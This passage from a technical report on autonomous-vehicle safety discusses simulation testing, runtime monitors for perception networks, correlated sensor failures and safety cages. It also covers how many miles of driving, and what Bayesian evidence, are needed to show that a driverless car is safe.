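A search program can look for such cases more directly. It runs a scenario, measures how close the car came to a failure (for example, its smallest distance to a pedestrian), and changes the scenario slightly. It usually keeps changes that reduce the distance. A variant called simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change that increases the distance, so that the search doesn't get stuck near a harmless scenario. AsFault, a program by Gambi and colleagues, generates virtual roads on which self-driving cars leave their lane.

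Searching for failures in simulation helps engineers find faults to correct, but it is a poor way to estimate risk. Ten failures may all come from variations of one situation that almost never occurs on the road. A search that finds no failures may have started in the wrong place or stopped too early. To estimate risk from the failures, engineers must know how often each scenario occurs on the road, which they cannot learn from the simulator.

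### Simulated and real images

A simulated failure matters only if a real car would fail in the same way. To test this partly, Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of real video that had similar steering angles. On average, the steering errors on simulated and real images differed by 0.7° for the Autumn network, 0.6° for Komanda and 2.0° for Chauffeur. The difference was within 2.5° for more than 95% of the pairs with Autumn and Komanda, but for only 66% with Chauffeur. They concluded that simulated images are a reliable alternative to real ones for testing.

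This conclusion is too favorable, because 2.5° is also the limit for an acceptable result. A network with an average error of 0.5° on real images and 2.9° on simulated ones would count as consistent, even though it passes one test and fails the other. The real video was sunny throughout, so the comparison provides no evidence about simulated snow or fog.

How realistic a simulated image looks to a person is a poor guide to how a network will respond to it. Removing the colour from the real images changed the steering angles by no more than 0.006° on average, so wrong colours in the simulator would hardly affect these networks, though they might make a network that recognises traffic lights fail completely. Chauffeur had larger errors on the simulated images in all the inconsistent pairs. Ul Haq and colleagues suspect that it had adapted too closely to the texture of real images, which would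 make the simulation too strict a test. A simulation can also be too lenient, for example if it shows pedestrians at night more clearly than a real camera does.

Some newer simulators use a network trained on recordings of a real drive, rather than hand-made 3D models, to generate images from positions that the car never occupied. The texture is closer to that of real images, and developers can compare a detection network's output on each recorded image with its output on the reconstruction. But this comparison works only along the recorded path. If the car steers badly and leaves that path, there are no real images to check the simulation against.

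Imperfect simulators can still reveal real faults. Ul Haq and colleagues cite a 2017 study of robot navigation by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, in which simulation revealed most of the bugs known from outdoor tests and several that those tests could not have detected. Many such bugs don't depend on how an image looks, but perception does, so developers have to repeat at least some simulated perception tests with a real car to check whether the results agree.

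### Conditions outside the test

These tests cover only conditions that developers happened to record or that somebody thought to include in a scenario. If no attribute describes a pedestrian in a carnival costume, none of the more than 2³² attribute combinations contains one, and a search program cannot find a failure involving one either.

Salay and colleagues reserve part of their risk calculation for hazards that nobody has listed. They suggest basing its size on a catalogue of pre-crash situations published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The catalogue covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, leaving 0.6% for everything else. They note that this method assumes data on crashes by human drivers also apply to automated cars, and that it leaves out unreported crashes. But a network can make mistakes that people rarely make, such as braking hard for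 a traffic cone that it has classified as a pedestrian. Engineers can measure how often such mistakes cause crashes only by collecting data from automated cars on the road.

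## Can the vehicle notice that its own network is wrong?

During a drive, the car has no correct answer to compare its network's output with. A runtime monitor therefore relies on indirect signs that an output may be wrong, such as an unusual image or a pedestrian who suddenly disappears from the object list. Such a monitor can also do harm. SMIRK's anomaly check, for example, rejected many images of a road worker whom the network had detected.

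### Inputs, activations and outputs

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors by whether they observe a network's inputs, internal activations or outputs.

A common input monitor uses an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Developers train it on ordinary driving images, so it usually reconstructs these well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor computes the average squared error

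e(x) = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is one of n pixel values and x̂ᵢ its reconstruction. It raises an alarm if e(x) exceeds a threshold, which developers might set so that 5% of ordinary held-out images exceed it.

A monitor that averages an autoencoder's reconstruction error over the whole image can easily miss a pedestrian in a carnival costume. If the person fills 0.5% of the image and the error there is ten times the usual one, the average rises by only 4.5%. Developers can instead check the error in a smaller area around each detection, but this doesn't cover pedestrians the detector has missed. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) adds that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so an image that is hard for the autoencoder may be easy for the detector, or vice versa.

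Activation monitors avoid this mismatch because they use values from inside the detector. A simple version stores each neuron's smallest and largest output during training and raises an alarm when a new output falls outside that range. Other versions measure how far the activations are from familiar ones. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) applies this idea to CenterPoint, a network that detects objects in lidar data. For each frame, it summarises the activations in 3,200 numbers, such as the mean and maximum of each group of neurons. It then finds the 50 most similar training frames in which the detector missed nothing, and averages the squared distances to them.

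Suppose each frame is represented by two numbers, the three nearest good training frames are (0.7, 0.3), (0.8, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.3), and the alarm threshold is 0.05. A new frame at (0.8, 0.3) has squared distances of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04, which average 0.03, so the monitor raises no alarm. A frame at (1.2, 0.6) has an average squared distance of 0.32, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Output monitors check whether results are certain enough, physically plausible and consistent over time. To check certainty, a monitor can compare the spread of an ensemble's confidences with a threshold. A plausibility check can catch a tracked pedestrian who moves five metres between two images taken a tenth of a second apart, because the implied speed is 180 km/h and at least one position must be wrong. For consistency, *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) gives a rule that the confidence must exceed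 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while a detected pedestrian is within 30 metres. In one simulated scene, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, and the confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. A monitor that counts over the last 20 frames would find only 17 (85%) above 0.8 and raise an alarm.

The rule needs very little computing time, but it applies only after the network has detected the person at least once. If the network never detects the pedestrian in the costume, there is no confidence score to drop.

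### The false-alarm calculation

Suppose a camera records ten images a second, and a monitor flags 95% of the images on which the network is wrong and 5% of the others. An hour of driving produces 36,000 images. If the network is dangerously wrong on one image in 10,000, the hourly figures are:

- wrong outputs: 3.6, of which the monitor flags 3.4
- false alarms: 5% of the remaining images, or about 1,800
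- share of alarms that are correct: 3.4 / 1,803, or about 0.2%

A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable and would probably cause rear-end collisions. Manufacturers can tolerate far more false alarms if they use the alarms only to select recordings for upload.

Most perception errors that matter last for several images, so the car could react only after five flagged images in a row. How much this helps depends on whether false alarms cluster. If r is the probability that one false alarm follows another, the number of false alarms per hour that last at least five images is

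36,000 · 0.05 · (1 − r) · r⁴

The first three factors give the number of separate runs of false alarms, and r⁴ is the share of runs that reach five images. Suppose also that each real failure lasts exactly five images, which gives 0.72 failures an hour. If the monitor's misses are independent, it flags all five images in 0.95⁵, or 77%, of those failures.

| Probability that another false alarm follows | Five-image false alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are correct |
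|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.01 | 98% |
| 50% | 56 | 1% |
| 90% | 118 | 0.5% |

Filtering works extremely well if false alarms are independent, but it hardly helps if they cluster. They are likely to cluster because whatever makes one image unusual, such as fog or a strangely dressed road worker, is usually still there in the next.

Filtering also takes time. The fifth image comes 0.4 seconds after the first, during which a car at 70 km/h travels almost eight metres. As with Uber's one-second delay in Tempe, reducing false alarms delays the response to real danger. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) analyses this trade-off mathematically for networks that predict the paths of road users. Its monitor accumulates evidence that prediction errors have changed, and a stricter limit on false alarms makes it slower to detect the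 change.

Engineers can also make the monitor ignore alarms that don't matter in the current driving situation. SMIRK, for example, needs its network only when the radar has found an object less than four seconds away. If this happens in 1% of images, the monitor raises only about 18 false alarms an hour. If all the dangerous errors also occur in those images, 16% of alarms are correct, up from 0.2%. But if the errors are spread evenly over the drive, the share stays at 0.2%, because the restriction removes correct and false alarms in equal proportion.

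### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Much research on monitors concerns out-of-distribution detection, or recognising inputs unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues argue that monitors should instead be judged by whether they detect wrong outputs. A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, and it also makes mistakes on familiar ones.

Published results for detecting unfamiliar objects are good. *LARAD* (2026) describes a program that marks the pixels of unfamiliar objects in road images. With the threshold set to find 95% of such pixels, it wrongly marked 4% of ordinary pixels on the RoadAnomaly dataset and 0.04% on Fishyscapes Static. These rates still correspond to about 41,000 and 400 pixels in an image of 1,024 by 1,024, so a car would need a rule for deciding which groups of marked pixels to react to. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) warns that scoring only the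 road area hides detections elsewhere that would cause false alarms in use.

Detecting wrong outputs is harder. Yatbaz and colleagues tested their monitors on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving. They counted a frame as bad if CenterPoint missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. This happened in 15% of frames. They compared the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a bad frame receives a higher alarm score than a good one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

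| Monitor | AUROC | Good frames flagged when it catches 95% of bad frames |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's highest confidence score | 0.436 | 96% |
| Distance to 50 good training frames | 0.617 | 87% |
| Trained monitor, one frame | 0.686 | 82% |
| Trained monitor, four frames | 0.704 | 76% |

The trained monitors are small networks that learned from labelled examples which activations accompany a missed object. Using four frames helps a little. But when set to catch 95% of bad frames, even the best monitor flags almost four fifths of all frames, and only 18% of its alarms are correct. If it flagged every frame, 15% of its alarms would be correct. With a higher threshold, the monitor flags 24% of good frames but catches only half of the bad ones.

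Confidence scores did worse than guessing at identifying frames with a missed object. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because such frames tend to contain more objects, so at least one usually gets a high score. Better calibration would not solve this problem, since a missed object may have no score.

The results for LARAD and CenterPoint are not directly comparable, because one is measured in pixels and the other in lidar frames. Many of the missed road users may also have been irrelevant to the car's next manoeuvre. Even so, a good score at recognising unfamiliar objects is weak evidence that a monitor will detect missed pedestrians. Ferreira and colleagues also report that several methods with good results in the original papers performed poorly when retested under common conditions.

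Yang and Wang report a much higher detection rate for their rule about confidence. In the CARLA driving simulator, they ran a pedestrian detector in 100 scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people. The detector failed in 31 of them, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of those. But they defined a failure as a violation of the same requirement the monitor checks, so a high rate is unsurprising. In the two failures the monitor missed, the network classified the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the network must never classify a real pedestrian as a statue. A car could apply that rule only if it had already identified the object as a pedestrian.

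Their monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes. They calculate that this result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6% per scene. If each scene lasted 30 seconds, a rate of 3.6% would mean about four false alarms an hour.

### Do camera and lidar fail together?

A second sensor gives a monitor information that the first network did not have. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera without affecting the radar.

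*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain et al., 2024) describes a monitor that compares the object lists of a camera network and a lidar network. The monitor calculates a zone around the car from its speed and steering angle, and removes all objects outside that zone. It matches objects across the two lists if their class, size and distance differ by less than set thresholds. If any object remains unmatched after a time limit, the monitor reports an inconsistency. It gave the right result in all three scenes of a very small test, which used a stationary model car, a wooden dummy and a toy traffic light.

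If both networks miss a pedestrian, however, both lists are empty and the monitor reports that they agree. The value of the comparison therefore depends on how often this happens. If the networks fail independently, the probability is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) · P(lidar misses)

If the camera network and the lidar network each miss 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian in one case in a million. But if the lidar network also misses a tenth of the pedestrians the camera network misses, the rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

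Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera network and a lidar network on the same scenes from nuScenes and recorded which of 187,544 objects each one found. Their counts make it possible to test the assumption of independence:

| Objects | Camera network misses | Lidar network misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
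|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |

Joint misses are about one and a half times as common as they would be if the sensors' errors were independent, and almost twice as common within 10 metres, where they are most dangerous. This is probably partly because small or half-hidden objects give both sensors little to measure. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) had already warned that developers cannot assume independence even when networks receive different data, although its experiments did not cover sensors as different as camera and lidar.

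The miss rates overstate how often a car overlooks a person. The objects include traffic cones and vehicles more than 50 metres away in every direction. Cao and colleagues also required a detection to overlap well with the object's true position, so an error of 40 centimetres counts as a miss for a pedestrian whose box is 70 centimetres wide. The second sensor is still useful, since the lidar network found 42% of the objects that the camera network missed.

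Some faults affect redundant sensors in ways that are hard to detect. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a sensor that has moved slightly out of alignment, which still appears healthy but reports every object in the wrong place. A frozen or delayed image can also corrupt the data before the software combines it with data from other sensors.

### Safety channels and cages

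An alarm reduces risk only if the car can do something safer than follow the network. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, evaluates monitors by the trade-off between the share of images they accept and the error rate among those images. Suppose a network is wrong on 20 of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 100 images, including 15 of the wrong ones. The error rate among accepted images falls from 2% to 0.6%, but the car must still do something when an image is rejected. In SMIRK, when the monitor rejected an image of a real pedestrian, the car didn't brake.

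One solution is a second, much simpler channel that can take over from the network. In a simplex architecture, a powerful but unproven controller drives as long as a monitor classifies its behaviour as safe. Otherwise the car switches to a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly. Ferreira and colleagues consider this hard to transfer to perception, because few simple controllers can drive without learned perception. A basic lidar program can detect an object ahead but cannot reliably tell a pedestrian from another moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for everything would be too cautious to be useful.

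A safety cage leaves the network in control and only limits its commands. For example, it can calculate the highest speed v at which the car could still stop before the nearest obstacle:

v·τ + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Here d is the measured distance, a the braking deceleration and τ the delay before the brakes act. With a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the cage allows 78 km/h at a distance of 40 metres and 52 km/h at 20 metres. If the network outputs a higher speed, the cage replaces it with the limit.

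This division of labour lets engineers use some of the methods that fail on a neural network. They can read the cage's code, trace it to a safety goal and test each of its conditions. They also don't need to prove anything about the network's output. For the highway motion predictor, a solver needed hours to show that the suggested sideways speed never exceeds 3 m/s, whereas a cage can enforce any such limit with a single comparison. But the cage is only as reliable as its measurement of d. If its sensor misses the obstacle, the limit is too high, and if the sensor registers spray from a truck as an obstacle, the car brakes unnecessarily.

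### The minimal risk manoeuvre

If the car can no longer drive safely, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a minimal risk condition, usually a standstill and preferably away from traffic. Yang and Wang distinguish this manoeuvre from two milder reactions in which the car keeps driving. It can switch to a backup system, or it can continue with restrictions, such as a lower speed and a longer distance to the vehicle ahead. False alarms are less disruptive when the reaction is milder, so the monitor can use a lower threshold for these reactions than for an emergency stop.

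Stopping immediately is not always the safest choice. Ferreira and colleagues note that emergency braking may be dangerous on a motorway. Handing control to a human is impossible in a driverless car, and even where it is possible, they note that it can be dangerous when a fast reaction is needed.

A gentler stop takes longer. Braking from 130 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 18 seconds and 326 metres, and a lane change to the hard shoulder adds more time. Throughout, the car must still detect the lane and other vehicles, even though the alarm may have been about its ability to do so. It therefore needs a source of perception that the original problem does not affect. For the same reason, Aslam and colleagues argue that future automated cars must be able to keep operating after a failure rather than only shut down, but they left the design of that reaction to later work.

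### When training makes the monitor less useful

Monitors seem to make a safety case easier to build. Suppose a network creates one dangerous situation every 10,000 kilometres, and an independent monitor prevents 99% of the resulting crashes. The car would then crash once every million kilometres. Engineers could establish this by testing the network and the monitor separately, which would take far less driving than measuring the crash rate directly. If developers improved the network, they could simply put its new rate into the same calculation.

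*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this reasoning in the CARLA driving simulator. An end-to-end network drove the car, and a monitor that used no machine learning tracked obstacles with lidar and triggered emergency braking. Five versions of the network, saved at successive stages of training, each drove in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points with different amounts of traffic and random variations.

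They first let the network drive without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the recorded commands with the monitor connected, and allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This let them measure what share of the same crashes the monitor prevented.

The second and fifth versions were the safest without the monitor:

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
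|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 2 | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 5 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 2 | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 |
| Twice both | 5 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

Version 5 was safer than version 2 on its own but more dangerous when paired with the monitor, at every level of traffic. It had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could have handled, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of its remaining crashes. With twice as many vehicles, the monitor needed to prevent 66% of version 5's crashes to match version 2, but it prevented only 60%.

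Averaged over the traffic levels, version 5 with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. Engineers who had measured the monitor's effectiveness with version 2 and assumed it would stay the same would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low. The monitor's effectiveness depended on the network's errors, even though the monitor used a different sensor from the network and contained no learned components.

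The experiment used a simulated car that crashed every few kilometres, far more often than a commercial product would, and the difference in normal traffic is small enough to be due to chance. The five versions also come from a single training run, during which the crash rate with the monitor fell overall, from 0.228 to 0.125 in normal traffic. The monitor made every version safer, but the test could not show any harm from it, because its false alarms never made the car brake. These alarms occurred in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation's time steps, or 144 to 360 times an hour.

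Terrosi and colleagues claim to have shown only that the effect can occur, not that it is common. That is enough to invalidate a safety case that assumes the monitor's effectiveness is constant. A manufacturer that retrains its network therefore has to test the network and the monitor together again, even if the monitor is unchanged.

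## How much driving would show that the system is safe, and can some of it come after release?

The most direct way to test a network and its monitor together is to drive the complete car in real traffic and count the crashes. This requires no simulator and no specification of what a pedestrian looks like, and the car may meet conditions that nobody thought of. However, the car must be driven a long distance, because fatal crashes are rare even with human drivers.

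### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car causes r deaths per mile on average, and every mile carries the same risk independently of the others. The probability of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To exclude the rate r with confidence C, testers need this probability to be no higher than 1 − C. Solving for n gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this formula to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, the car must drive 275 million miles without a death, since −ln(0.05) is about 3.0. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

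The 95% means that a car as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting through the test without a death. It is not the probability that the car is safe. Cars safer than human drivers often fail too. A car with half the human death rate has a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of it has a 74% chance. If one person dies, the test needs 435 million miles in total to reach the same confidence, and if two people die, it needs 578 million.

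Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance for deaths, injuries and crashes, with the time a hundred cars would need:

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
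| Measure a rate similar to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show a 20% improvement on the human rate | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The last row assumes testers want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. If they accept a 50% chance, 5 billion miles would be enough to detect the improvement in the death rate. For an improvement of only 5%, the figure rises to 215 billion miles.

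The human benchmark also changes. The US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts it at 1.19 for 2024 and 1.10 for 2025. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports an official early estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the 275 million miles to 294 million. Over a test lasting more than a decade, the human rate could change by as much as the improvement testers hope to show.

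### Constant risk, typical roads and unchanged software

The formula assumes a constant death rate, test driving that represents later use, and software that stays the same. None of these assumptions holds exactly.

The risk per mile differs between a dry motorway and an icy side street. This matters little if the test includes each condition in the right proportion, because the formula then applies to the average risk. But distribution shift, such as the change from summer to winter, changes that average. Crashes are not fully independent either, since all cars in a fleet have the same network weights. If the network fails on a new type of road marking, many cars may fail on it in the same week.

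Test driving is seldom typical of how customers drive. Suppose a car causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on motorways and 2.5 in cities. If testers drive 90% of their miles on motorways, they will measure an average of 0.7 and conclude that the car is safer than human drivers. Customers who drive half their miles in cities will see a rate of 1.5. Developers also usually test with a trained operator who can take over, so a record without deaths reflects the performance of both the car and the operator. They can analyse each takeover to estimate what the car would have done alone, but the result is partly a simulation.

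No developer would leave its software unchanged for 12.5 years while competitors improve theirs. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) models the trend in disengagements, the moments when a human driver takes over. Its data came from 51 months of road tests by Waymo, a developer of driverless taxis, which updated its software during that time. In later work, the team accepts such trends for planning tests but not as evidence of safety. An update can make takeovers rarer and still introduce a rare fatal error.

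### Counting crashes and near misses

Counting crashes, which are more common than deaths, would shorten the test. Bishop (2016) suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list. He estimated from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, which a hundred cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. Thomas (2016), under the same title, replied that the test cars must encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

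Even on identical roads, the argument depends on crashes being as deadly as before. In the US figures for 2013, there were about 174 reported crashes for every death. A driverless car might avoid most minor collisions in car parks but occasionally hit a pedestrian at full speed because it failed to detect them. If it had half as many crashes as human drivers, and each were three times as likely to kill, it would cause 50% more deaths. The human crash rate is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported, so if a company recorded every crash, however minor, its cars would seem less safe than they are against official statistics.

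Extreme-value methods use near misses to estimate how often a collision would happen. Suppose engineers record every encounter in which the time to collision falls below one second. They then fit a curve for the share of these encounters in which it falls by at least a further y seconds:

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes the typical size of the further fall, and ξ determines how quickly very close encounters become rare. A collision corresponds to y = 1. If σ is 0.2 seconds and near misses occur once every 10,000 miles, the estimate depends strongly on ξ:

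| ξ | Share of near misses that become collisions | Miles per collision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 10 million |
| 0 (limit of the formula) | 0.7% | 1.5 million |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 580,000 |

Engineers would need many close encounters to tell these values of ξ apart. The method also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses, which is plausible for late braking. But if the worst collisions happen because the network never detects the pedestrian, data on late braking are little help in estimating how often those collisions occur.

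### Splitting the claim between sensors

Another way to reduce the test driving needed is to measure parts of the system separately and use the results to calculate the risk of the whole. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (SIFAD) (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW did this for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and the driver must take over on request. Werling and colleagues call reliance on test driving alone the "approval trap", because a manufacturer would build the car and then need many years to show that it is safe.

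Their simplest example has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Since a sensor with no misses so far may still fail, the engineers estimate each failure probability as

(failures + 1) / (encounters + 2)

This gives p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is

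p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 · 10⁻⁵

To reach the same estimate for the complete car, testers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, or a hundred times as many.

The saving comes entirely from the assumption of independence. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is hidden from all three sensors, for example behind spray from a truck. The failure probability then rises roughly tenfold, to about 1.1 · 10⁻⁴. A test with 1,000 encounters has only about a 10% chance of including such a pedestrian. Camera and lidar networks missed some of the same objects in the nuScenes recordings, which suggests that shared failures are a realistic concern. Werling and colleagues recommend using different types of sensor, with networks trained on separate data, and they model known common causes explicitly. They concede that engineers can hardly estimate the remaining dependence from so few failures.

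To assess the whole system, engineers list hazard scenarios and build a statistical model of each, covering traffic, sensor errors, braking and injuries. They take the frequency of traffic conditions from customers' cars and measure rare situations on a test track. A computer then draws many random cases from each model and averages the injury risk.

In one invented example, human drivers cause 1.5 severe or fatal injuries per 10 million hours in such traffic jams. Proving that rate by driving alone would take about 20 million hours without an event. The engineers instead simulate 100,000 cases in which another vehicle partly blocks the lane, and find a probability of severe injury of 5.6 · 10⁻⁵. The scenario occurs once every 50 hours, so this scenario alone leads to

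0.02 · 5.6 · 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 · 10⁻⁶ severe injuries per hour

This is more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios combined. In the model, the car's speed contributes most to the risk, so the engineers limit how much faster it may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

SIFAD lets engineers find and correct a danger before anyone drives the car in traffic. The simulation's margin of error, about 20% in this example, accounts only for random sampling, not for mistakes in the model. If nobody lists a scenario, its risk counts as zero. Werling and colleagues know of no method that can guarantee a complete list, which is one reason they also require field monitoring.

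### How earlier evidence changes the distance

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that engineers know only how far a car has driven. In practice, a manufacturer has already tested the network, the monitor and the brakes, and Bayesian statistics can include the results of those tests. Engineers describe their beliefs about the death rate before the road test as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with the miles driven.

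The prior matters a great deal when the test contains few or no deaths. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) compares two standard priors for engineers without specific knowledge. A flat prior gives all rates equal weight, while a Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near zero. Choosing the Jeffreys prior for mathematical convenience can therefore make the car look safer.

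Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which does not require a complete prior. Engineers state only what they can justify, such as "we are 90% confident that the death rate is at most a hundredth of the human one", and the method finds the least favourable prior that fits this statement.

Let ε be the target rate, θ the confidence that the car meets it, and p the rate that the engineers want to exclude. If nobody dies in the test, the least favourable prior has only two possible rates. With probability θ, the rate is exactly ε, so the car only just meets its target. With probability 1 − θ, it lies barely above p, where the test is least likely to reveal the danger. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is

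θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Setting this equal to C and solving for n gives

n = [ln(C/(1 − C)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε)

For the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a target a hundred times lower and 95% confidence, the required distances are:

| Confidence before the road test | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

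A justified confidence of 90% therefore reduces the required driving by three quarters. But the remaining 69 million miles would still take a hundred test cars more than three years, and engineers must justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple, independently verified safety channel and on how often similar systems turned out to be as safe as expected. For a new kind of network, there are few similar systems to count. The simulations of cars with a lidar monitor also showed that the benefit of a safety channel can shrink as the network improves.

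With 90% initial confidence, a single death raises the mileage the method requires from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The initial statement allows that a car that meets its target may be almost perfect, in which case a death would be extremely unlikely. In the least favourable case, the death is therefore strong evidence that the car does not meet its target. Engineers could reduce the figure by justifying a more detailed prior, but if they did so after the death, critics could reasonably suspect them of fitting the assumptions to the result.

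A member of the team wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another message to a system-safety mailing list, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference is still more useful than the plain bound, because manufacturers who use it must state how much of their case comes from driving and how much from earlier belief.

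### The case for evidence from the field

The replies to Kalra and Paddock reduce the driving needed before release, but each adds an assumption that only driving can check. Advocates of field monitoring can build their argument on this:

1. Before release, manufacturers cannot drive far enough to show directly that a car causes no more deaths than human drivers.
2. Simulations, redundancy calculations and prior beliefs need less driving, but they depend on assumptions about traffic and about the system that may be wrong.
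3. A fleet in service drives the missing distance quickly and meets conditions that nobody thought to test.
4. The manufacturer can detect dangerous behaviour and correct it, or switch the function off, before many people come to harm.
5. The remaining risk during this period is fair to the people who bear it.

If all five premises hold, a manufacturer may release a function before proving its death rate, provided that it monitors the fleet.

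The numbers support the third premise well. A million cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year cover 27 million miles a day, so they reach 275 million miles in about ten days. The hundred test cars would need 12.5 years to drive the same distance.

If the system is only as safe as human drivers, about three people die in those ten days. At 95% confidence, r times n is always 3.0, so ruling out any death rate means driving far enough that cars with that rate would be expected to kill three people. A larger fleet covers the distance sooner, but the expected number of deaths is the same.

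Human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so an equally safe system would add none. If the system were worse than expected and caused deaths at five times the human rate, 15 people would die in ten days, 12 of them because of the release. Injuries would reveal the problem sooner. At the human rate, the fleet would cause about 21 reported injuries a day, so a fivefold increase would be obvious within a day if the manufacturer learned of injuries that quickly.

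The fourth premise depends on how quickly a manufacturer learns of a danger and acts on it, and statistics about distance driven cannot establish this. The fifth is an ethical claim, and people who accept the same numbers disagree about it.

### Waiting, trust and consent

Delaying release leads to avoidable deaths if the new system is safer than human drivers. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) covers the effects of a release over many years, so a policymaker can weigh small early risks against larger later gains. The gains may grow if developers use what they learn from early cars to improve later ones.

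NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts deaths on US roads that year at 36,640. If automated cars took over a tenth of the driving and were 10% safer, they would prevent roughly 370 deaths a year, so delaying their release by five years would result in more than 1,800 preventable deaths. If they were 10% more dangerous, they would cause about 370 additional deaths a year.

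Policymakers would have to know which of these cases applied. Detecting a 10% improvement in the death rate takes about 51 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula. The argument for early release is therefore strong when the evidence points to a large improvement and weak when the expected improvement is small. An early series of deaths could also delay the technology by destroying public trust. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) argue that to gain this trust, automated cars will have to be at least as safe as people expect conventional vehicles to be.

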